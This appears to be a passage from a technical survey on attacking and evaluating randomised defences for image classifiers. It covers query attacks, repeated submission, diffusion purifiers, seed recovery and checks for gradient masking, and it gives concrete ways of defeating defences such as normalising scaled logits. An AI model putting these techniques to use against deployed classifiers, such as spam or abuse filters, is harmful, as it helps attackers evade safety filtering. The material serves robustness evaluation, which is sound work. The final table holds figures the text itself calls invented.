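Averaging helps some attacks much more than others. With the total still fixed at 10,000 queries, averaging ten answers raised Square Attack's success rate from 69.9% to 87.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.7% to 82.9% on ImageNet. NES gained 4 points on CIFAR-10 and lost 2 on ImageNet, because averaging meant it could take far fewer steps. Raising its limit to 100,000 queries increased its success rate on ImageNet from 23.8% to 30.9%, and the average successful attack then took 7,582 queries instead of 2,532. But NES used a step of 0.001 in these tests, a twentieth of the noise, so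 a larger step would probably have raised its success rate more than averaging did.

### Noise in the features and the scores

Later defences moved the noise further into the network. The defence in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) adds noise to the features inside the network, which again lowers clean accuracy somewhat. Attackers who averaged five or ten answers weakened this defence even with the same total number of queries, though it still did better than the other defences compared. Another defence adds noise to the logits.

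*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) instead multiplies all the logits by one random number $m$, chosen anew for each query. Suppose a two-class model gives probabilities of 90% and 10%. With $m = 0.5$ the service reports 75% and 25%, and with $m = 2$ it reports 98.8% and 1.2%. The leading class never changes, so accuracy doesn't fall. But the confidence scores become less reliable, and their average calibration error rose from 2.7% to between 4.0% and 4.5%.

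The comparison covers the four kinds of defence on one CIFAR-10 network, using Square Attack at ε = 0.05. The first column gives success rates for up to 10,000 queries without averaging.

| Defence | Accuracy lost | No averaging | 25 answers averaged | 100 answers averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.02 on the image | 3.4 points | 79.0% | 94.9% | 84.9% |
| Noise on the logits | 0.4 points | 66.2% | 87.2% | 84.4% |
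| Noise on the features | 0.6 points | 70.9% | 84.9% | 83.9% |
| Scaling by 0.5 to 10 | None | 59.9% | 62.5% | 74.1% |
| Scaling by 0.5 to 1,000 | None | 43.1% | 75.7% | 73.2% |

The attack succeeded less often against the first three defences with 100 answers than with 25, probably because it ran out of queries before taking enough steps.

Random scaling looks like the best defence here, but the last two rows probably overstate its protection, because Dashtbani and colleagues' adaptive tests used only averaging. In their threat model, the service returns the scaled logits themselves. Since $m$ multiplies every logit, an attacker can remove it completely by dividing the list of logits by its Euclidean length, which takes one query instead of 100. The result still shows how close the leading class is to losing its lead. If the service returned probabilities, an attacker could do much the same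 with their logarithms, except where rounding had turned small probabilities into zeros.

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, propose a defence that uses no randomness. It computes the slope that an attacker wants to find, then alters the reported probabilities so that the measured slope points in a different direction. It does not change the top predicted class, and it takes about 15% longer per image. With 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the defence reduced Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7%, compared with 47.3% under random scaling.

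The evidence that this defence withstands an adaptive attacker is weak. On an ImageNet network, plain Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of images, but the two adaptive versions succeeded on only 24.0% and 30.1%. One of them averaged ten answers, which only uses up queries when the defence always gives the same answer. The other reverses direction whenever it stops making progress. Dashtbani and colleagues had designed it for a different defence, against which it raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%.

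Random scaling and gradient confusion are both gradient masking against query attackers, since they leave every wrong label unchanged. Dashtbani and colleagues accept that scaling does not stop attacks that use only labels, though such attacks need thousands of queries, while the best score-based attacks may need dozens. Transfer attacks don't need scores either. Qin and colleagues excluded them, arguing that attackers seldom have the target's training data, but Papernot and colleagues' early substitute attack worked without that data on simple digits. Input noise that changes a few percent of labels should not make a substitute much harder to train, so transfer attacks remain the main untested threat to these defences.

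### One lucky error

A query attacker has to search for a perturbation. Someone who faces a randomised classifier may not need one. If a classifier labels an image correctly with probability $p$ on each run, and each run uses independent noise, the probability that it gets $N$ submissions all right is $p^N$:

| Right on one run | 10 submissions | 100 submissions | 1,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
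| 90% | 34.9% | 0.003% | About 0% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Lucas and colleagues call this the "nag factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. A classifier that draws its noise once and reuses it has the same average accuracy on a single submission as one that draws new noise each time, but if it classifies an image correctly once, it will do so however often the attacker resubmits that image.

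They measured the effect on randomised smoothing. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they classified 100,000 noisy copies, split the answers into groups of $n$ and took a vote within each group. They used the share of groups that voted correctly as $p$ for that image, and averaged $p^N$ over all the images. Accuracy fell as the number of submissions grew, while the fixed-noise version's accuracy stayed level. Even with votes over 100 copies, the number Cohen and colleagues had used, accuracy was lower than the fixed-noise version's.

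The test images in that experiment carried no adversarial perturbation, so every error was an ordinary mistake that the attacker could simply wait for. A reliable adversarial example makes $p$ close to zero, so it works the first time and the attacker can pass it on to others. An attacker trying to get one spam message past a filter may not care which kind of error lets it through, but one who needs a particular camera to misread a sign at a particular moment needs a reliable adversarial example.

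The average of $p$ over many images doesn't show how many of them will survive repeated submission. Suppose a defence is right on half of its runs. If it always gets the same half of the images right, 50% survive any number of submissions. If every image has a 50% chance on each run, only about 0.1% survive ten submissions.

### Purifiers on the tenth try

Most tests of DiffPure purified each attacked image only once. Wang, Fu and colleagues, in *DiffHammer* (2024), purified each one ten times and also changed the attack. They suggest that the purifier's random draws fall into two groups: those that one perturbation can fool together, and those that each need a different one. Averaging the gradients of both groups pulls the attack in conflicting directions, as it did with the two opposed linear networks. At each step, DiffHammer looks for a change that would fool as many of ten draws as possible,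 and gives more weight to the gradients of the draws that change would fool.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, then found faults in the gradient code of earlier attacks. One fault was that rounding could make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. They also tested a majority vote over ten purifications. Below, all results under attack are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

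| Attack | Right on an average run | Right on all ten runs | Right by majority of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Wang and colleagues) | 91.0% | 76.6% | – |
| PGD, averaged gradients (Wang and colleagues) | 52.7% | 31.1% | – |
| DiffHammer (Wang and colleagues) | 42.5% | 22.7% | – |
| AutoAttack, corrected gradients (Kassis and colleagues) | – | 17.2% | 39.5% |
| DiffHammer, corrected gradients (Kassis and colleagues) | – | 10.2% | 38.3% |

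Even without an attack, DiffPure gets nearly a quarter of the images wrong at least once in ten runs. The fair baseline for the second column is therefore 76.6%, and the result under DiffHammer is 54 points lower.

The images differ a great deal in how vulnerable they are. If each had had a 42.5% chance of being classified correctly on each run, only about 0.02% would have survived all ten runs, but 22.7% did. Under attack, 46.3% of the images were classified correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others. The rest were either right on all ten runs or wrong on all ten.

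Kassis and colleagues' figures for all ten runs come from a harsher test than ten purifications per image. Their attack checks ten purifications after every step, takes up to 100 steps and stops at the first error, so an image may face as many as 1,000 purifications, and some of the errors must be due to chance. The majority column is less sensitive to chance errors. The two attacks differ by only three images out of 256 in that column, so DiffHammer's special weighting seems to add little once the gradients are right.

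Correct gradients mattered even more for MimicDiffusion, a purifier that generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Its developers had reported 92.7% accuracy under attack. Kassis and colleagues computed the gradient through the guidance, which earlier attacks had missed, and cut accuracy to 25.8% when the defence took a vote over 128 runs. All 128 runs were correct for only 2.7% of the images.

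Wang and colleagues also put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier that kept 60.0% accuracy under attack without it. Adding DiffPure lowered accuracy to about 52% on an average run and 35% over ten runs, so it weakened the classifier against a single try and much more against repeated tries.

They advise testing at least as many runs as the attacker will get, and they proved that fewer than $M$ test runs cannot give an unbiased estimate of robustness to $M$ submissions. For example, one run per image cannot distinguish the two 50% defences described above.

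### Larger votes

Taking a majority vote over many noisy copies of an input makes the answer less dependent on luck. If 60% of noisy copies get the right label and the rest share one wrong label, a vote over 101 copies is right about 98% of the time. If an attacker submits the input 100 times, the chance that every vote is right is only about 13%. With 1,001 copies, the vote fails less than once in a billion tries.

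By the same arithmetic, voting hurts the defender when fewer than half of the copies are right. It therefore helps with images that the attack causes to be misclassified only some of the time, but not with those misclassified most of the time.

Each extra copy also requires another run, which takes a lot of compute for a diffusion purifier. Kassis and colleagues used votes over 128 purifications on CIFAR-10 and found that larger votes increased robustness to ordinary attacks. They then defeated these votes with a perturbation that changes neighbouring pixels together, so that the purifier's noise hides it less easily. This attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, where the votes were smaller. The attack is limited by a measure of how different two images look to people, not by ℓ∞ distance, so the result is little evidence about robustness at 8/255. However,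 a real attacker is not bound by that ℓ∞ limit either.

Qin and colleagues point out that voting over many noisy copies of an input also helps query attackers, because the service averages out noise that the attacker would otherwise have to average out. Their defence therefore adds noise only once per query, but this lets an attacker succeed when a single draw of noise happens to cause an error.

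### Limits on queries

A service can also limit how often people try. Ten tries is a reasonable model for a login page that locks the account after repeated failures. At $p = 0.99$, an attacker gets through 9.6% of the time with ten tries and 63% of the time with 100. Limits also make averaging much less practical, since it takes thousands of nearly identical queries.

Kassis and colleagues object that filters for spam, phishing or child abuse images often keep no record of who sent what, so an attacker can retry freely. A service could compare each new image with earlier ones and block close copies. Qin and colleagues note that an attacker can then spread the queries over a long period, which forces the service to store and search a long history.

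### Fixed seeds

The remaining option is to fix the random seed, as Lucas and colleagues recommend. If the service uses the same noise $v$ for every image, an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting an image. But the query attacker now measures $f(x+\mu u+\nu v) - f(x+\nu v)$. In a linear model the noise cancels exactly, however small the step, so the defence no longer hinders query attacks.

The service could instead compute the seed from the image and a secret key. Identical images would then get identical answers, while each of the query attacker's probes would still get new noise. But changing one pixel by a single level also produces a new seed, so a persistent attacker can send 100 almost identical images and get 100 independent chances. No way of choosing the seed can keep the noise that spoils a query attacker's measurements without also giving a persistent attacker more tries.

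The defender must also keep a fixed seed secret. An attacker who has the weights and learns the seed has the same advantage as in a fixed-seed evaluation, and smoothing loses its certificate. A leaked seed exposes every image the service classifies until the defender changes the seed, whereas an attacker who learns one draw of fresh noise can exploit it only for that run.

An attacker who has the weights can also find a short or default seed without a leak from the defender's computer. The attacker runs the network under one candidate seed after another and compares the results with a few answers from the service. Replacing the seed regularly limits the damage, but each new seed gives anyone who resubmits an old image another chance to fool the network.

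## Tests that separate real robustness from a spoiled gradient

Most of the developers above attacked their own defences before publishing, and other researchers then lowered the scores with better attacks. Simple comparisons can show that an attack is too weak before anyone has a better one. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs in 2018, and many developers now use them as a checklist.

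### Five warning signs

These tests rely on similar reasoning. An attacker with more options or more information should never do worse, so if one does, the attack is flawed.

1. A single-step attack succeeds more often than PGD. PGD can take the same step and then improve on it, so it has probably got stuck at a point where the loss is well below its maximum.
2. A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one. The white-box attacker can run any black-box attack too, so the gradient must be a poor guide.
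3. An attack with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fails. This attacker could simply replace the image with a picture of something else.
4. Random search finds adversarial examples that PGD misses. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
5. A larger budget does not raise the success rate. Every change allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed under the larger one.

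The ballot classifiers showed the third and fifth signs, and the masked TRADES runs showed the second. The fourth sign seldom appears with images because random changes rarely cross a decision boundary. The third sign needs some allowance for noise, since a very noisy classifier may give the right label by chance whatever the attacker submits.

A sign of masking shows that the attack is weak, but the weakness may have another cause. For example, a single-step attack beat DeepFool against random resizing partly because DeepFool stops just across the decision boundary.

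Finding no sign of gradient masking is even weaker evidence. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, which estimates the gradient from differences in a model's scores. SPSA beat PGD on only one type of model, and the paper concludes that the others do not mask gradients. But SPSA mostly used 16 samples per estimate, on images with 784 pixels. Such an estimate has a correlation of only about 0.14 with the true gradient, so PGD could beat SPSA and still be a poor attack.

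### A defence that passed the checklist

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case of masking. Developers nevertheless began to treat a pass as proof, and *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, by Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, gives a counterexample. They took an existing defence, parametric noise injection, whose developers had reported that it showed none of the five signs. (The developers had ticked off the fourth without a random search, because PGD already broke the network at larger budgets.)

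Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with adversarial training throughout. Some had no noise, and the others had learned noise on their weights or activations. The attack was PGD with ten steps and five restarts, first with one draw of noise per step and then with the gradient averaged over 25 draws. These are the results at ε = 4/255:

| Noise | Clean | PGD, one draw | PGD, 25 draws |
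|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 50.9% | – |
| Weights, one strength per layer | 82.0% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| Weights, one strength per channel | 82.5% | 60.4% | 42.6% |
| Weights, one strength per element | 79.8% | 63.4% | 48.0% |
| Activations, one strength per layer | 82.1% | 55.1% | 42.6% |
| Activations, one strength per channel | 81.9% | 55.9% | 43.3% |

When the attack uses one noise draw per step, the noise seems to add between 4 and 12 points of robustness. When the attack averages over draws, every noisy network is 3 to 8 points less robust than the one without noise. A transformer trained on all 1,000 classes showed the same reversal, from a gain of 3 to 4 points to a loss of about 1.

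The checklist misses this because the noise weakens the gradient without destroying it. Suppose a single draw gives the right sign for 63% of the pixels, as in the earlier example, and the model is linear with weights of similar size. One step then achieves 26% of the largest possible shift in the score, because 63% of the pixels move it the right way and 37% move it the wrong way. PGD does better by taking more steps, random guessing achieves almost nothing, and a larger budget still helps. No warning sign appears, even though averaging over 30 draws would achieve about 93% of the shift in one step. The five signs come from comparing an attack with weaker attacks, or with itself at another budget, so a mediocre attack can show none of them.

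The counterexample is incomplete because Popovic and colleagues did not repeat all five checks on their own networks. They relied on the developers' checklist results, which came from CIFAR-10 networks. The noisy networks were also more accurate on clean images, so they may have traded some robustness for accuracy. Neither point shows that the apparent gain in robustness was real, since it disappeared in every network once the attack averaged its gradients. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but say that even this may not catch every case.

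### Enough steps, enough draws and the right gradient

An evaluator should keep strengthening an attack until accuracy stops falling. *MemLoss* (2025) reports such a plateau for an adversarially trained network without noise, whose accuracy was 52.23% after 40 steps of PGD, 52.13% after 200, and 52.10% after both 500 and 1,000.

Attacks on other networks need far more steps. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 pretrained, non-randomised image networks with a small ℓ2 budget. ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its originally correct classifications after 10 steps but only 8.4% after 200, while another network lost just 2 points. The 10-step scores did not predict which networks' accuracy would fall sharply with more steps (the rank correlation was −0.006).

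A better predictor was how much further PGD got than a single step. Let $D_{\text{PGD}}$ and $D_{\text{step}}$ be the amounts by which the two attacks reduce the correct class's lead over its nearest rival, and let $L$ be the reduction that the gradient at the clean image predicts. Huang and colleagues call the following quantity drift:

$$\rho = \frac{D_{\text{PGD}} - D_{\text{step}}}{L}$$

If the gradient predicts a reduction of 4, a single step achieves 1 and PGD achieves 5, the drift is 1. Drift after 10 steps had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later collapse. Using drift to choose networks for the long attack could save a lot of computing, because the 200-step attacks took 41 GPU-hours and the 10-step ones about 2. If an evaluator could run the long attack on only 11 networks, all 11 of those with the most drift would be among the 17 that lost at least 20 points. Choosing by the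 10-step score would find five of the 17.

An attack on a randomised defence also needs enough random draws at each step. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* advises averaging the gradient over many draws instead of running many single-draw attacks and combining their results. Liu and colleagues found that a diffusion purifier's accuracy under attack kept falling as they added draws, though by less each time.

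However, accuracy can also level off because the attack is flawed. With parametric noise injection, accuracy levelled off after about 40 single-draw steps, but averaging gradients over several draws then broke the defence. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), Nie and colleagues increased the number of draws until DiffPure's accuracy stopped falling, at 20, but more draws could not remove the numerical errors in their gradients. Liu and colleagues later used exact gradients and only ten draws per step, and reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 70.64% to 55.96%. An evaluator therefore has to vary steps, draws and step size together, and check that the gradient is correct.

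Attacking the parts of a defence separately can also help. When a defence chooses randomly among networks, the ARC attack targets one network at a time, because their gradients can cancel when averaged. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) reports a similar result for a detector that combines scores from noisy copies of an image. EOT on the whole detector was a weaker attack than ordinary PGD on the underlying noise-free score. It is sensible to run both attacks and keep the stronger one for each image.

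### What counts as a success

Chance can make a randomised defence score too high or too low. An attack that stops at the first wrong answer may stop too early. Suppose the classifier gets an almost unchanged image right on 99% of draws, and the attack checks one draw after each of 100 steps. Even if the attack makes no progress, it has a 63% chance of seeing an error. If it does, it stops and submits an image that the classifier will almost certainly get right.

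Restarts create the opposite error. Suppose 20 restarts produce 20 perturbations that each fool the classifier on half of all draws. If an evaluator tries each one on ten draws and keeps the best, it will have succeeded on about 79% of those draws on average, but it will succeed on only 50% of new ones. The evaluator should therefore choose the perturbation with one set of draws and score it with another.

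### AutoAttack and its randomised version

AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that RobustBench uses, removes many of the choices that evaluators get wrong. One of its two versions of PGD uses cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss that divides one gap between logits by another, so multiplying every logit by 100, as defensive distillation did, doesn't change the loss. According to Talluri, AutoAttack's developers re-tested more than 50 defended models and lowered the accuracy of all but one, often by more than 10 points.

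AutoAttack's version for randomised models keeps only the two forms of PGD, with each gradient averaged over 20 draws, so it has no gradient-free attack that could expose masking. Nie and colleagues found that the standard version was sometimes stronger against DiffPure, so they ran both and reported the lower accuracy. Sitawarin and colleagues also found the randomised version weaker than the standard one against defences that use random transformations.

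Liu and colleagues' corrected version, which no longer accepts a candidate after a single error, lowered accuracy on diffusion purifiers by up to 10 points. Its results were similar to those of PGD with 20 steps and ten draws, but it took nearly 25 hours on one purifier, about five times as long as PGD.

### A deterministic copy and a grid search

Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a randomised defence also test a version with fixed noise. This version always gives the same answer for the same image, so luck no longer affects the score, and an evaluator can search for adversarial examples by brute force.

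A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, too many to search exhaustively, so the method searches a small slice. The evaluator picks between one and six perpendicular directions, divides each into evenly spaced points, and tests every combination within the perturbation budget. The experiments used 1,001 points for one direction and nine points per direction for six, or up to 531,441 combinations. The evaluator then runs random search and PGD within the same slice. If the grid finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, the gradient is a poor guide for finding them.

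They tried this on k-winners-take-all, the non-random defence with a jumpy gradient, at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The table shows how many images each method fooled the defence on, out of those where at least one method succeeded.

| Search method | Undefended network | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 98% | 95% |
| Random points | 99% | 88% |
| PGD, 1 start | 92% | 63% |
| PGD, 10 starts | 100% | 86% |
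| PGD, 20 starts | 100% | 91% |

PGD with ten starts found every vulnerable image in the undefended network. Against the defence, it missed 14% of the vulnerable images. With six directions, it missed 17% even with 20 starts.

A grid search tests the gradient, but it cannot measure robust accuracy. Six directions chosen at random capture only about 4% of the length of any particular adversarial direction, so searching the slice they span will miss most adversarial examples. The method also requires a classifier that always gives the same answer for the same input. A noisy classifier that is right 99.9% of the time would make about 530 chance errors over the largest grid.

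### Current practice

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a defence network whose units behave like coupled oscillators. The oscillators start in random states, so the network's answers can vary between runs. Without adversarial training, it still kept 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 under the randomised version of AutoAttack.

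Habibi and colleagues also ran several checks for masking. Accuracy under PGD fell from 79.80% with 10 steps to 76.10% with 100, and Square Attack was weaker, leaving 81.81%. Both results are reassuring, but adversarial examples made on a separate ResNet-50 cut accuracy to 70.59%, which is the second warning sign. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge this and say stronger adaptive attacks may lower the score further.

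The transfer result also affects their claim about what makes the network robust. Under AutoAttack, a special form of pretraining appeared to raise robustness by 11.65 points, from 64.98%. The gain falls to 5.6 points if each network is scored by the lower of its AutoAttack and transfer results. Changing the oscillators from two dimensions to four raised clean accuracy to 92.06% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack to 0.03%. The two-dimensional oscillators may really be more robust, or they may only look that way because they spoil the gradient. Testing the two-dimensional network on adversarial examples transferred from the four-dimensional one would help to tell which.

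Some evaluators examine the path an attack takes as well as its final score. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded 20-step PGD attacks on small networks trained on clothing images. Early in the attack, the gradient's direction changed much more from step to step in one adversarially trained network than in another (mean cosine similarities of 0.20 and 0.76). The network with the less steady gradient was still more robust at both attack budgets, so an unsteady gradient does not prove masking. However, Durgule did not run a gradient-free attack to rule masking out.

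Durgule also argues that networks with similar loss curves can differ greatly in robustness. The evidence is weak because the loss curves come from a budget of 0.1, but the contrasting accuracies, 8.35% and 68.24%, come from a budget of 0.2. At 0.1, the two networks' accuracies were also similar, at 73.0% and 75.3%.

Automated screening still needs more work. Talluri's AUTO-ART checks for masking before it runs computationally intensive attacks, using the average length of the gradient, the gap between white-box and black-box results, and the gradient's sensitivity to noise. It raises a warning when two of these signals are triggered together. Talluri reports a detection rate of 92%, but measured it on the same 12 masked configurations used to set the threshold for the first signal. That signal also flags long gradients, while defensive distillation and rounding produce gradients of zero.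 A network with either defence would probably trigger only the second signal and pass.

### A protocol for one noisy classifier

Suppose an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network adds new random noise to its activations on every run and classifies each image from a single run. Its developers report 60% accuracy at ε = 8/255 under PGD with 20 steps and one noise draw per step. An otherwise identical network trained the same way without noise scores 50%, so the developers claim that the noise adds ten percentage points.

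The evaluator first writes down the rules. The attacker knows the weights and the noise distribution, but not the draws, and gets one attempt. The score is the average accuracy over 100 new draws for each of 1,000 attacked images, so its standard error is at most about 1.6 points. The evaluator uses separate draws to guide the attack, choose between candidates and compute the final score. Another program checks that every saved image is within the perturbation budget.

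The tests then run roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Test | Possible outcome | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the five warning signs | Examples transferred from the twin leave 53% | The original attack missed at least 7 points |
| | No sign appears | The worst kinds of masking are unlikely, but weaker masking is still possible |
| Hold the noise fixed, nudge the image and compare the change in loss with the gradient's prediction | They disagree | The code is faulty or a layer has no useful derivative, so the attack needs a corrected gradient or BPDA |
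| | They agree | The gradient is right for one draw, but may differ greatly between draws |
| Raise the draws from 1 to 80 and the steps from 20 to 500, with several step sizes | Accuracy falls to 48% and levels off | At least 12 points were masking |
| | Accuracy levels off at 57% | More of the same attack will not help, but a different one might |
| Turn the noise off, attack that network, and test the images with the noise on | 45% | The noise was still spoiling the averaged gradient |
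| Fix the noise and tell the attacker the draws | 56%, against 57% with secret draws | Keeping the draws secret adds almost nothing |
| | 20%, against 57% | The 37-point gap is masking, real protection from secret draws, or both |
| | 70%, against 57% | The fixed-noise attack is failing, because extra knowledge cannot hurt an attacker |
| Run a grid search on the fixed-noise version | PGD misses many images that the grid finds | The network masks its gradient even without randomness |
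| Submit each attacked image ten times | 57% on an average run, 30% right on all ten | The 57% applies only to an attacker with one attempt |

The developers have to attack the noise-free twin just as strongly. If it falls from 50% to 49% while the noisy network levels off at 57%, the noise may add eight points against a single attempt. The developers should publish the attacked images and the code, because a better attack could still remove the gain. If the noisy network instead falls to 48%, the noise has added nothing, and the twin is the better choice because it gives the same answer every time.
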